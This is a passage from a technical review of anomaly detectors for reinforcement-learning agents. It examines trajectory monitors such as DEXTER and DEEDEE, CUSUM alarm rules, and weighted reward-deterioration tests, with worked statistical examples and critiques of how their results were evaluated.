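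| Quadruped: stiffer joints (stronger version) | 112.9 | 0.51 | 103.0 | 0.49 |

The monitor immediately detected changes to the whole image, but it took dozens of steps to detect several mechanical faults, and surprise was no better than chance at detecting the stiffer joints. RIQN had a short detection delay on Cartpole, but this is less impressive given that its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%.

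The AUROC figures measure the surprise score without the bound. On SeaQuest, surprise separated clean from changed steps well, but the bound took 46 steps to raise an alarm. PP-MARE, which had a lower AUROC of 0.88 but a tuned threshold, took 24 steps. The bound may be slower there because it keeps false alarms rare, and it has no setting that lets an engineer adjust this tradeoff.

Detection performance also depends on the world model. When a transformer-based model replaced DreamerV2, false positives on Freeway stayed at or below 1%, but the AUROC for invisible cars fell to 0.77 and the delay rose to eight steps.

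The monitor can also raise false alarms when a change sends the agent somewhere new. In a grid-world experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the agent had learned to walk from left to right through a door to a goal, so it had hardly ever seen the door from the far side. They disabled the goal and counted only contact with the fake goal as novel. The agent turned back, and the monitor flagged the unfamiliar view of the door. The monitor's accuracy was 0.49, rising to 0.91 after they retrained the agent from both sides of the map. The low false-positive rates therefore apply to the paths a trained agent normally takes, much as a conformal limit applies only to states like those in the calibration set.

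### Limiting false alarms does not ensure detection

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false alarms. The one-step monitor for the windy lander met its 5% limit but missed most of the windy steps. A conformal threshold at the 95th percentile would give the same result, and more calibration data would not improve it, because clean data contain no information about the wind.

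Guaranteeing detection requires an assumption about the fault. If every fault that matters shifts a Gaussian prediction error by at least three standard deviations, a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations gives false alarms on 5% of normal steps and flags at least 85% of faulty ones. The monitor flags smaller faults less often, so the engineer has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the machine.

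Tests on labelled faults can provide some of that knowledge. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitored a real crane using cameras, with one threshold for prediction errors and another for changes in the crane's estimated dynamics. They recommend calibrating both during normal operation, but for the F1 scores they report over 80 normal and 160 faulty runs, they chose the thresholds on validation runs that included faults. Those scores therefore measure performance with thresholds tuned on payload collisions and weakened motors, and may not carry over to other kinds of fault.

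## Trajectory monitors: patterns over many steps

Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) to catch the patterns over time that PEDM ignores. It scores windows of ten steps. DEEDEE, a later monitor by some of the same researchers, keeps the ten-step window but computes only two statistics for each reading.

### Noise that is correlated over time

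Most earlier tests either added independent noise at every step or made a constant change, such as stronger gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues objected that real faults often cause errors that persist. A smudge on a robot's camera lens distorts every image in a similar way. If each error is small, a one-step predictor has little to detect, even though the errors may damage the robot over time. They also criticised earlier monitors for raising alarms on single scores, although Danesh and Fern's alarm rule already accumulated scores.

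To produce persistent errors, Nasvytis and colleagues used autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on an earlier one:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is new random noise at each step, and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. When φ = 0, the errors are independent of each other. When φ = 0.95, the value in the paper's illustrations, an error of 2 is followed by an error of 1.9 on average. In a second version, Yₜ = φYₜ₋₂ + εₜ, each error depends on the one two steps earlier and is independent of the one just before it.

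Three kinds of test environment use this noise. In ARTS (Autoregressive Time Series), there is no system to control, and the observation is the noise itself. ARNO (Autoregressive Noised Observation) adds the noise to the agent's observations, which is a sensory anomaly. ARNS (Autoregressive Noised State) adds it to the state, which is a semantic anomaly. ARNO covers Cartpole, Reacher and Acrobot. ARNS leaves out Acrobot, where noise in the state tended to increase the agent's reward.

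In ARNO and ARNS, each agent was trained with independent noise strong enough to cut the reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%, so even the clean data contain noise. At a random step, the noise becomes correlated and stays that way until the episode ends.

Correlation can also increase the variance of noise. If ε has variance 1, the variance v of Y settles where v = φ²v + 1, so v = 1 / (1 − φ²). With φ = 0.95, v is 10.3, about ten times the variance of the independent noise. The two-step version has the same variance. A state monitor would then be able to separate correlated from independent noise by the size of a single reading, with an AUROC of 0.81.

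Nasvytis and colleagues state that they changed only the correlation of the noise and kept its magnitude constant, but do not explain how. They generated the noise with statsmodels, a Python library in which the user sets the standard deviation of ε. Keeping the variance of Y constant at φ = 0.95 would require multiplying that setting by 0.31.

The results suggest that the variance stayed constant. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 and 0.50 on the pure series. If the variance had grown tenfold, a PEDM with an accurate model of the clean noise would have reached about 0.77, because many readings would have landed far from all its samples. With constant variance, its expected AUROC is 0.5. When the noise is independent, earlier readings don't help PEDM predict the next one, so its anomaly score depends only on the size of that reading, and the sizes have the same distribution before and after the change.

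The order of the readings, by contrast, provides strong evidence. A monitor with exact models of both processes would gain −½ ln(1 − φ²) ≈ 1.16 nats per step, more than twice the gain from late readings on the ring. The likelihood ratio would typically grow by a factor of 3.2 per step and reach about 35,000 after nine steps.

### Scoring a window with isolation forests

The fault is not known in advance, so DEXTER computes many different features and checks whether they look unusual. It computes them with tsfresh, a Python library that summarises a series of numbers. The features include the minimum, the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between readings k steps apart, and measures of how strongly the series oscillates at different frequencies. *DEEDEE* reports a total of 794 features per reading and window, which would make 6,352 per window for the lander's eight readings.

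DEXTER then fits a separate isolation forest, which is a collection of random trees, to the features of each reading. Each tree repeatedly splits a sample of clean windows at a random point on a randomly chosen feature. Unusual windows tend to end up alone after fewer splits.

For example, suppose one feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The first cut falls at random between 1 and 10, so it isolates the 10 with probability 6/9, while isolating the 3 takes at least two cuts. DEXTER passes each new window down the trees and scores it higher if it reaches the end of a branch after fewer cuts. The score for the time step is the average over all the forests.

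DEXTER makes every cut within the range of the clean values, so its score stops rising once a fault has pushed the features out of that range. A feature slightly above the largest clean value gets the same score as one a thousand times larger.

Having so many features also makes it harder to detect a fault that alters only one of them. A typical implementation builds each tree from 256 windows and allows at most eight cuts along a branch. With 794 features, a branch has only about a 1% chance of using any particular one, so such a fault hardly changes the score. Correlated noise is easier to detect because it alters many features at once. For instance, it reduces the number of peaks in a window and the spread of the readings.

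### Accumulating scores with a cumulative sum

DEXTER+C decides when to raise an alarm by using a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. The general form is

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + scoreₜ − reference − slack)

The reference is usually the average clean score, and the slack is a small margin by which a score must exceed the reference before the sum g grows. Low scores reduce g, but it never falls below zero, so a long normal period does not delay a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold.

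In this example, the reference is 1.0, the slack is 0.2, and a fault begins at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Sum g | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the alarm comes at step 6, one step after onset, and with a threshold of 1.05, it comes at step 8. A threshold of 0.05 would cause a false alarm at step 2. A monitor that raised an alarm only when a single score exceeded 1.8 would miss the fault.

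DEXTER+C uses the average clean score as its reference and has no slack. The only setting left to choose is the share of clean episodes that may cause a false alarm, which Nasvytis and colleagues set at 1%. But without slack, the sum tends to rise even under clean conditions, and more so in longer episodes, so the threshold has to be high.

Suppose that the scores are independent and Gaussian and an episode lasts 200 steps. Without slack, the threshold has to be almost 40 standard deviations for a 1% chance of a false alarm per episode. With a slack of half a standard deviation, a threshold of about eight is enough. If a fault raises the average score by one standard deviation, the sum takes about 40 steps to climb from zero to the threshold without slack, but only about 16 with it. With slack, however, the sum no longer climbs steadily when a fault raises the average score by less than the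 slack.

The published algorithm also calibrates the threshold with a sum that can fall below zero, but in deployment it resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative. Resetting can only raise the sum, so the false-alarm rate exceeds its target. With independent scores and long episodes, a 1% target gives an actual rate of about 2%.

### What DEXTER caught

Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER with PEDM and with two statistical methods for detecting when a data stream changes. The better of the two, OCD, looks for changes in the average of one or more readings. They also added a cumulative sum to PEDM and called the result PEDM+C. The table averages their results over noise strengths and the one-step and two-step versions. Delays are in steps, and a missed fault counts as a delay of the full episode, about 200 steps.

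| Test | PEDM: AUROC | OCD: AUROC | DEXTER: AUROC | PEDM+C: delay | DEXTER+C: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure series | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 200 | 24 |
| Noised observations, Cartpole | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 146 | 17 |
| Noised observations, Acrobot | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 165 | 20 |
| Noised observations, Reacher | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 109 | 79 |
| Noised states, Cartpole | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 58 | 26 |
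| Noised states, Reacher | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 197 | 136 |

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests. OCD did fairly well on the simpler tasks, probably because correlated noise stays above or below its average for several steps and so resembles a shift in the average. On Reacher, both statistical methods usually raised an alarm within the first few steps of the episode, whether or not the fault had begun.

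PEDM averaged 0.67 on Reacher with noised observations, but it scored between 0.81 and 0.87 with one-step noise and between 0.50 and 0.51 with two-step noise. A transition contains two successive observations, whose errors are similar under one-step noise but independent under two-step noise, as in the clean data. This result also supports the view that the variance stayed constant, since stronger noise should have raised PEDM's prediction errors in both versions.

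DEXTER was also weak on Reacher. With noisy states and one-step correlation, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56, and DEXTER+C's average detection time was at least 193 steps, so it missed most of these faults.

Nasvytis and colleagues, unusually, report either AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger. A monitor whose scores fall after a fault begins therefore also counts as successful, although an alarm that triggers only on high scores would miss that fault. Reporting the larger value also means that no monitor can score below 0.5, and one that cannot detect a fault will on average appear slightly better than chance.

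### Suspiciously good results on tiny faults

Nasvytis and colleagues also tested DEXTER on the faults used by Haider and colleagues, such as scaled actions, altered body mass and outside forces. With severe faults on Cartpole, PEDM had an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00, and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. PEDM+C raised an alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. With minor faults, DEXTER usually scored higher than PEDM, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.76 on both Cartpole and Reacher.

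Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that the two monitors complement each other and suggest combining them. They attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe faults to its need for a longer window, but this does not explain why its AUROC on Cartpole was lower for every severe fault than for its minor version. A stronger fault should be easier to detect, or at least no harder once the features are out of range.

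Natural drift in the scores may explain the pattern. The test again compared scores from before and after onset within the same episode, so drift could make even a 1% change look detectable. Drift in either direction would count because the reported AUROC is never below 0.5; the 0.25 that RIQN scored on Pusher's minor faults would have been reported as 0.75. Mittag and colleagues later ran both versions of DEXTER on clean episodes in six other environments and found no sign that drift made the detectors look successful. They did not include Cartpole or Reacher, so the question remains open for those tasks.

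A high AUROC did not guarantee an alarm either. When a severe outside force pushed Reacher's arm, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, but PEDM+C took 200.8 steps on average, so it almost never raised an alarm in time, possibly because a few large errors in clean episodes had made its threshold too high.

In Mittag and colleagues' later comparison of fifteen detectors, DEXTER ranked sixth, just behind PEDM, and the two versions of DEXTER were by far the slowest to score a transition.

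### DEEDEE: two statistics per reading

DEEDEE replaces the 794 features with two and keeps the rest of DEXTER's design, including the ten-step window and one isolation forest per reading. The first statistic is the average of the reading over the window. The second measures how close the latest value is to the nine before it:

k = s × exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²

If the earlier values are close to the latest one, d is small and k is close to its maximum, s. If they are far from it, k is close to zero. For example, with three earlier values of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 and a latest value of 1.1, d is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06.

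*DEEDEE* lists s and σ as settings to tune, but s should make no difference, because it multiplies every value of k by the same number and an isolation forest chooses its cuts in proportion to the range of the values. The width σ does matter, because k is practically zero for nearly every window if σ is too small, and practically s for all of them if σ is too large. The researchers chose σ using a further 100 episodes. If these episodes contained faults, the detector was tuned with some information about the faults before the test.

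DEEDEE's average AUROC over Cartpole and Reacher was 0.86 on noised observations, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER. On noised states, the averages were 0.79 and 0.70, and most of that difference came from Reacher, where DEEDEE scored 0.77 and DEXTER 0.60. According to the paper, DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noised observations, but in its table PEDM scored higher on Reacher with strong one-step noise, at 0.87 compared with 0.82.

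DEEDEE was also much faster to train. Fitting it to 45 Pusher episodes of 100 steps took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The difference from DEXTER is roughly the 600-fold saving that the paper claims.

The paper does not make clear whether the training data contained anomalies. It describes inserting an anomaly into each episode and then says that the same procedure produced the training data. If the researchers did not remove the steps after the anomaly began, all the detectors learned partly from anomalous data.

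### Why two statistics respond to correlated noise

*DEEDEE* calls it an open question why the monitor detects correlated noise when neither statistic measures correlation explicitly. Part of the answer follows from how correlation affects sums. If a reading has variance v and its values k steps apart have correlation ρₖ, the average of d is

2v × Σₖ (1 − ρₖ), for k from 1 to 9

Independent noise has ρₖ = 0 and gives 18v. One-step noise with φ = 0.95 has ρₖ = 0.95ᵏ and gives 3.9v, because the latest value is close to the ones before it. The second statistic therefore measures correlation, although it combines nine time lags into one number.

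Correlated errors also affect the window average. Independent errors mostly cancel over ten steps, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.32√v. Correlated errors tend to have the same sign and do not cancel, so the standard deviation rises to 0.92√v. As a result, about half of the windows with correlated errors have an average outside the range that contains 95% of clean averages.

Two-step noise affects both statistics less, lowering the average of d only to 11v and raising the standard deviation of the window average only to 0.68√v. DEEDEE's results fit this calculation, since its AUROC on noised observations was lower for two-step noise at every strength on both tasks.

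The second statistic can also detect the overshooting side engines, which pooled Mahalanobis scores missed. Because d compares the readings themselves, its average rises from 7v to 19v when the craft keeps switching sides instead of drifting slowly back to the centre, as it does in the clean flight.

### Do many anomalies leave the same simple traces?

*DEEDEE* concludes from these results that many different anomalies show up in a small number of simple statistics. The paper's explanation is that faults usually change either the overall level of a reading or its shape over a few steps, and that each statistic covers one of these. This is the best available argument for using one compact score for all kinds of fault. The explanation fits at least some of the faults that matter in practice, since a steady wind shifts the level and an overshooting engine changes the shape.

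An ablation that removed one statistic at a time supports the view that the two serve different purposes. On noised observations, the average AUROC was 0.78 with the window average alone, 0.82 with the similarity alone and 0.86 with both. On Haider and colleagues' faults in Reacher, the similarity alone scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to chance, so it contributed almost nothing there. The window average alone scored between 0.63 and 0.70.

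The only faults tested, however, are two forms of correlated noise, applied to observations or states, and Haider and colleagues' five changes to actions and physics. None of them freezes a sensor, delays observations, makes an actuator stick intermittently or disturbs the relationship between two readings.

The results on Haider and colleagues' faults are also weak evidence that DEEDEE responds to the faults at all. On Pusher, it scored 0.85 for minor action scaling and 0.76 for severe. For the other four faults, it scored 0.84 or 0.85 on the minor versions and 0.83 to 0.85 on the severe ones. A 1% change should be harder to detect than one of up to 100%. Timing could produce these scores, because once the Pusher arm reaches its stable position, the similarity rises and the window average settles, with or without a fault. A matched-time comparison would show whether timing is the cause,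 but the paper does not include one.

Some changes do not affect either statistic. Suppose each error depends on the one ten steps earlier, Yₜ = 0.95Yₜ₋₁₀ + εₜ, with the variance held constant. The noise then nearly repeats every ten steps, as it might if a part were vibrating. But a ten-step window never contains two values ten steps apart, so the values in each window are independent, as in the clean data. On the pure series, DEEDEE and DEXTER would both have an AUROC of 0.5, even though a monitor with an 11-step window could detect the pattern.

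Both monitors also process each reading separately. If a logging fault pairs the lander's height with the speed from another clean flight, each series looks normal by itself, so no forest can detect the fault. A Mahalanobis monitor that processes height and speed together can detect it. Nasvytis and colleagues leave features that combine several readings for future work.

*DEEDEE* ends by calling for harder benchmarks, including anomalies designed to deceive current detectors. It also asks whether the monitor can distinguish noise patterns or mainly detects that noise has appeared. The calculation above shows that, for the pure series with constant variance, the statistics respond to correlation alone, but it does not show that they identify its form, since many correlation patterns give the same average d.

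### Window length and brief faults

The choice of window length depends on how long a fault is likely to last. Suppose that a reading's clean values are independent with standard deviation 1, and a fault shifts m of the W values in a window by δ. The window's average moves by mδ / W, and its clean standard deviation is 1 / √W, so the shift is mδ / √W standard deviations. The table gives this value for a single large spike and for a small shift that fills the window.

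| Window length | One-step spike of 5 | Lasting shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 steps | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 steps | 0.5 | 5.0 |

A 100-step window makes the lasting shift obvious but hides the spike. It also responds slowly. After 25 steps, the lasting shift has moved the average by only 1.25 standard deviations, measured on clean data. Nasvytis and colleagues chose ten steps as a compromise between having enough data for the features and raising an alarm quickly. For a different monitor, Mittag and colleagues found that averaging scores over 20 steps instead of one raised AUROC but lengthened the detection delay by about four steps at the middle fault severity.

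Some statistics dilute a brief fault less than others. DEEDEE's second statistic reacts strongly to a spike, but only for one step. For independent readings with variance 1, the average of d is 18. If the latest reading contains the spike of 5, the average rises to 243 because the spike affects all nine differences. One step later, the spike affects only one difference and the average falls to 43.

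Averaging over readings causes a similar problem. If one of the lander's eight sensors fails and the others look normal, the final score rises by only an eighth as much as that sensor's own score, an increase that normal variation in the other seven can easily hide. *DEEDEE* raises this concern for systems with many readings but does not test it. Taking the highest score instead of the average would preserve a single sensor's signal, but with more readings, one is more likely to be high by chance.

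A cumulative sum partly removes the need to choose a window length, because weak evidence can keep adding up after it has left the window. But the sum is built from the window scores, and the noise that repeats every ten steps leaves their average at its clean value, so the sum has no steady upward trend. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using windows of several lengths at once. That would catch the repeating noise, but every extra window takes time to compute and adds another chance of a false alarm.

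### A longer window does not replace the actions

DEXTER and DEEDEE compute their features from states alone, so neither could detect the late readings on the ring at any window length.

Adding the actions as another series would not solve the problem in this design. On the ring, the commands are still fair coin tosses when the readings are late, so a forest fitted to the commands would not detect anything unusual either. A monitor can detect the fault only by comparing each command with the move beside it. A trajectory monitor could do this by computing its features from the errors of an action-conditioned model, such as the sequence of apparent slips. A window of that sequence would show both the higher slip rate caused by late readings and the clusters of slips that a one-step score cannot detect.

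## Monitoring the agent's rewards

The monitors described so far test for departures from clean behaviour, whether or not these do any damage. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, test instead whether a frozen agent's rewards have fallen. Their monitor needs no states, actions or model of the environment. According to Greenberg's summary of the work, its two main assumptions are that the episodes are independent draws from one distribution and that engineers have a reference set of recorded episodes with acceptable rewards.

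### Why rewards within an episode are not interchangeable

Standard tests for a falling average assume that data are independent and identically distributed, but rewards within an episode are neither. In Pendulum, for example, the agent must swing a pole upright and hold it there. Early rewards depend heavily on where the pole started, but once it is upright the reward hardly varies. Greenberg and Mannor found that the variance at one time step could be about 100,000 times the variance at another. Neighbouring rewards are also correlated, since a pole that is still swinging will probably still be swinging at the next step.

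In 10,000 clean episodes of HalfCheetah, each 1,000 steps long, the variance of the rewards kept changing until the end of the episode. Rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated, and the strength of the correlation depended on the time step as well as on the number of steps between them.

A common way to get independent data points is to average the rewards over each episode. However, the monitor then has to wait for the episode to end, and it gives noisy and steady time steps the same weight.

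### Weighting the time steps

Greenberg and Mannor treat the T rewards of an episode as one list, X, and estimate its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ from the reference episodes. They then suppose that a fault lowers the expected reward at every step by the same amount ε and leaves Σ unchanged. If the rewards are Gaussian, the log-likelihood ratio between faulty and clean episodes is

ln (Q(X) / P(X)) = −ε 1ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) − ½ ε² 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1

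where 1 is a column of T ones. The observed rewards enter only through the weighted sum

s = WX, with W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test raises an alarm when s is too low. Greenberg and Mannor call this the uniform degradation test (UDT). The value of ε does not affect how the test ranks episodes, so the engineer does not need to know how far rewards will fall.

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each step's weight is one divided by the variance of its reward. For example, an episode might have two steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault might lower each reward by 2 on average. The table compares three tests for this case, each with a 5% false-alarm rate.

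| Score | Average fall | Standard deviation | Fall in standard deviations | Faulty episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward only | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 64% |
| Plain sum, X₁ + X₂ | 4 | 10.05 | 0.40 | 11% |
| Weighted sum, X₁ + 0.01X₂ | 2.02 | 1.005 | 2.01 | 64% |

The plain sum, which is equivalent to the average, does much worse than the first reward alone because the second reward adds more noise than evidence. The plain sum would need 26 episodes to match the weighted sum with one.

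Correlation between rewards can give one of them a negative weight in the score. Suppose two rewards, X₁ and X₂, have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The best score is then proportional to X₁ − 0.25X₂, because subtracting part of X₂ cancels noise that the two share. This test flags 72% of the faulty episodes. But if a fault lowered only X₂, the score would rise and the monitor would be less likely to raise an alarm.

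Real rewards are rarely Gaussian. Greenberg and Mannor prove that, even so, the weighted test is at least as powerful as the plain average over a large number of episodes. The plain average needs G² times as many episodes, where

G² = (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ1) / T²

They also claim that G is greater than 1 whenever the eigenvalues of Σ differ, but this is not always true. Two rewards with variance 1 and correlation 0.5 give eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, yet both rewards get the same weight, so the weighted test is the plain average.

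Greenberg and Mannor propose a partial degradation test (PDT) for faults that lower only some of the rewards. The test computes Σ⁻¹(X − μ), which has one entry per time step, and adds up only the lowest entries (the lowest 90% in their experiments). A mixed test (MDT) runs PDT alongside standard tests.

### Controlling false alarms in repeated tests

An operator wants an alarm soon after a fault begins, so the monitor has to test repeatedly. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested at 40 points per episode, each time over two windows of past data, one about five episodes long and the other about 50. That makes 4,000 tests in 50 episodes. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would be practically certain. Dividing the 5% by 4,000 would keep the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, but it would make each test far too strict, because successive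 tests share most of their data and usually agree.

Their solution, BFAR (Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control), simulates the whole monitoring process on clean data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and join them into one long artificial run.
2. Carry out every test that the monitor would perform during that run. Each gives a p-value, roughly the chance of a score at least as low under clean conditions.
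3. Record the smallest p-value in the run.
4. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that 5% of the artificial runs have a smallest p-value below it.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the changing variances and the correlations within them, which drawing single time steps would destroy. The method also handles several tests at once, since the smallest p-value can come from any of them.

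The simulation needs enough repetitions. Greenberg and Mannor estimate each p-value by a second round of resampling, and with 999 samples the estimate cannot be lower than 0.001. If more than 5% of the clean runs reach that minimum, the threshold is also 0.001, and no fault can produce a p-value below it.

In the unchanged environments, the tests raised false alarms in close to 5% of runs. Greenberg and Mannor used 100 runs per test, and five false alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, a 5% chance per 50 HalfCheetah episodes means roughly one false alarm per million steps, far fewer than Danesh and Fern's monitors raised.

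### What the weighted tests detected

Greenberg and Mannor ran the tests on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated person who has to walk without falling. They recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes in each environment, then changed the environment and monitored 100 runs of 30 or 50 episodes for each change. The comparison included the plain average, a cumulative sum and Hotelling's test, which tests for a change in any direction in a set of averages.

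One group of changes raised the control cost, a penalty for using force. The new tests detected these increases in every run, usually within a few episodes, and did equally well when noise disturbed the pendulum's actions. The standard tests detected few of these changes. In Pendulum, the plain average failed to detect even a tripled control cost.

The control-cost results come from conditions that favour the new tests. Greenberg and Mannor give action costs as an example of a roughly uniform fall in rewards, which is what UDT assumes. The policy is also frozen, so the cost does not change how the machine moves, and these results do not show how quickly the tests would detect a damaged machine.

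In HalfCheetah, the noisiest rewards come late in the episode. For some changes, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with one full episode or even ten, much as the first reward did better than the plain sum in the two-step example. Of the two lookback lengths, the short one quickly detected a 30% increase in control cost, but detecting a 10% increase required the long one.

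UDT and PDT both failed to detect a longer pendulum pole, which lowered many of the rewards but slightly raised the few with very large weights. Only the mixed test worked for every change, though it was slightly less sensitive.

The method needs a lot of clean data. Greenberg and Mannor averaged HalfCheetah's rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which reduced Σ from 1,000 rows to 40. About 300 reference episodes were then enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors to 30 clean episodes, which would be too few to estimate an invertible 40-row covariance matrix.

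Some recent work detects changes while agents are still learning, which is harder because a learning agent's rewards change even when the environment doesn't. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts alarms before a change and repeated alarms after its first correct detection. One detector reacted early to a changed reward function but raised roughly 300 alarms before and after the change. *DARLING* (2026), which also combines learning with change detection, bounds the combined probability of false alarms and late detections over a series of changes.

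### A change that only rewards reveal

To test drift in the reward alone, Mittag and colleagues altered the recorded rewards and left every state and action unchanged. The scores of their transition detectors, which don't read rewards, stayed byte-for-byte identical. The AUROC of a cumulative-sum monitor that does read rewards went from 0.51 to 0.96 across the range of drift severities.

The rise from 0.51 to 0.96 reflects stronger drift, not the gain from adding rewards to a detector. None of the fifteen detectors in the study takes rewards as input, so changing the reward rule could not have changed their scores unless the software had a fault. Mittag and colleagues present the test as a check that each detector received only its intended inputs. But a changed reward rule makes a deployment OOD under their broad definition, so all fifteen detectors miss one kind of OOD by design.

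### Novelty and harm

A state or transition monitor detects differences from training, whereas a reward monitor is meant to detect when the agent is doing its job less well. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) cautions that an error in the model's predictions does not by itself imply danger or misbehaviour. On Cartpole, for example, PEDM detected severe faults that hardly lowered the return. An operator who cares only about keeping the pole upright would find most of those alarms a nuisance, and a monitor of the average return would rarely raise them.

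The weighted tests can raise an alarm even when the average reward rises. This happened when Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, because rewards fell at a few heavily weighted steps. They see this as an advantage, since a slight change may be the first sign of a damaging one. But an operator who wants alarms only when overall performance falls would have to count such an alarm as false.

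Monitoring rewards can detect a problem only after it has done harm, which may be too late. If the lander were rewarded only for a safe landing, the first bad reward would come with the first crash. A transition monitor could detect a weak engine while there was still time to abort.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, compared a reward monitor with their own monitor, which measures how well states and actions predict the next state, relative to how much all three vary. In 168 trials on HalfCheetah, their monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while the reward monitor detected 44.0%. The median delay was 42 windows of data for their monitor and 184 for the reward monitor.

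The size of that gap is uncertain. The reward monitor raised an alarm at three standard deviations from normal, without using Greenberg and Mannor's weights. Hafez and colleagues' monitor applied the same rule to four measures and raised an alarm if any one crossed the threshold. With independent Gaussian data, one measure would cross it by chance in 39% of clean runs of 184 windows, and at least one of four independent measures would do so in 86%. Overlapping windows and related measures may lower these figures, but the detection rates mean little without the matching false-alarm rates.

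A reward monitor also needs rewards during deployment, and Müller and colleagues expect that most agents won't have them. An agent that can compute its rewards does so from its own sensors, which can also fail. For example, the HalfCheetah robot is rewarded for running fast. If its speed sensor read too high, the recorded reward would rise even as the robot slowed down.

Two recent methods try to detect harm without waiting for a reward. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes an alarm for predictive models that keep adapting after deployment. The alarm signals when errors exceed a chosen tolerance, does not need the correct answers, and limits the chance of a false alarm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) uses the internal activations of a robot's policy to predict that a task will fail. On one set of simulated tasks, its monitor raised an alarm on 48% of failing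 episodes before the fastest successful attempt would have finished, compared with 39% for a monitor that did not keep learning. It raised false alarms on fewer than 9% of successful episodes in most tests, but on 19% to 37% when several changes occurred together.

Some damage does not show up in the rewards until it is too late. HalfCheetah's reward counts speed and control effort but not joint wear, so a fault that slowly ruins a joint without slowing the robot does not change the rewards until the joint breaks. Weighting the rewards differently would not help, because none of them measure wear. An engineer would have to add wear to the reward or monitor another signal, such as the joint's temperature.

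## Eight detectors against nine faults in LunarLander

Most developers tested their monitors on faults they chose themselves, which makes the published figures hard to compare. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew built OOD-RL-Bench to run different kinds of monitor on the same flights, and released it as a preprint in July 2026. Their demonstration tests eight detectors against nine faults in LunarLander.

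The same frozen policy controls the lander in every flight. It averaged about 230 points over 30 flights, above the 200 that count as a solution in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation. Mittag and colleagues fitted all eight detectors on the same 30 clean flights, then recorded 20 flights with each of the nine faults, 180 in all. Flights last up to 500 steps, and the fault always begins at step 166, which leaves at most 334 steps to detect it.

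Five of the detectors use methods from earlier sections: Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, an autoencoder, ensemble disagreement and PEDM. Only PEDM and ensemble disagreement use the actions. The time-series detector resembles DEXTER but is simpler. It computes the average, the spread and the step-to-step changes of each reading over a window of recent states, then scores how far these numbers are from their clean values. The CUSUM detector adds up each reading's deviations from its clean average. The last detector, Lyapunov divergence, measures how fast the flight diverges from a similar clean one.

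### Edited recordings and live faults

For five of the faults, Mittag and colleagues recorded a clean flight and edited its states from step 166 onwards. They applied the other four while the lander was flying, because these faults change where it goes and the policy then reacts to its new position. Editing a recording can't reproduce this. If "fire main engine" were replaced with "do nothing" in a recorded flight, the lander would still slow down as if the engine had fired.

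Unlike in Danesh and Fern's benchmark, the policy flew with healthy sensors, and only the detector's copy of the readings was edited to add faults. Each edited flight therefore differs from the original only by the fault, which makes the comparison clean. But this method leaves out the policy's reaction to false readings, which might give a state monitor more to detect. It resembles a fault in logging or transmission more than a broken sensor.

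### The trace of each fault

A severity σ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault. The five edited faults work as follows:

- Sensor noise adds independent Gaussian noise to all eight readings, with a standard deviation of σ times that of the reading over the clean flight.
- Dropout sets each reading to zero with probability 0.8σ at each step. At σ = 0.5, all eight readings survive on fewer than 2% of steps.
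- Broken correlations shuffle some of the readings across time. At σ = 0.5, four of the eight readings keep their usual values but in random order, so the recorded height might come from one moment and the speed from another.
- A regime switch shifts every reading by 2σ standard deviations and widens its spread.
- Observation delay replaces each state with one from up to ten steps earlier and leaves the logged actions alone.

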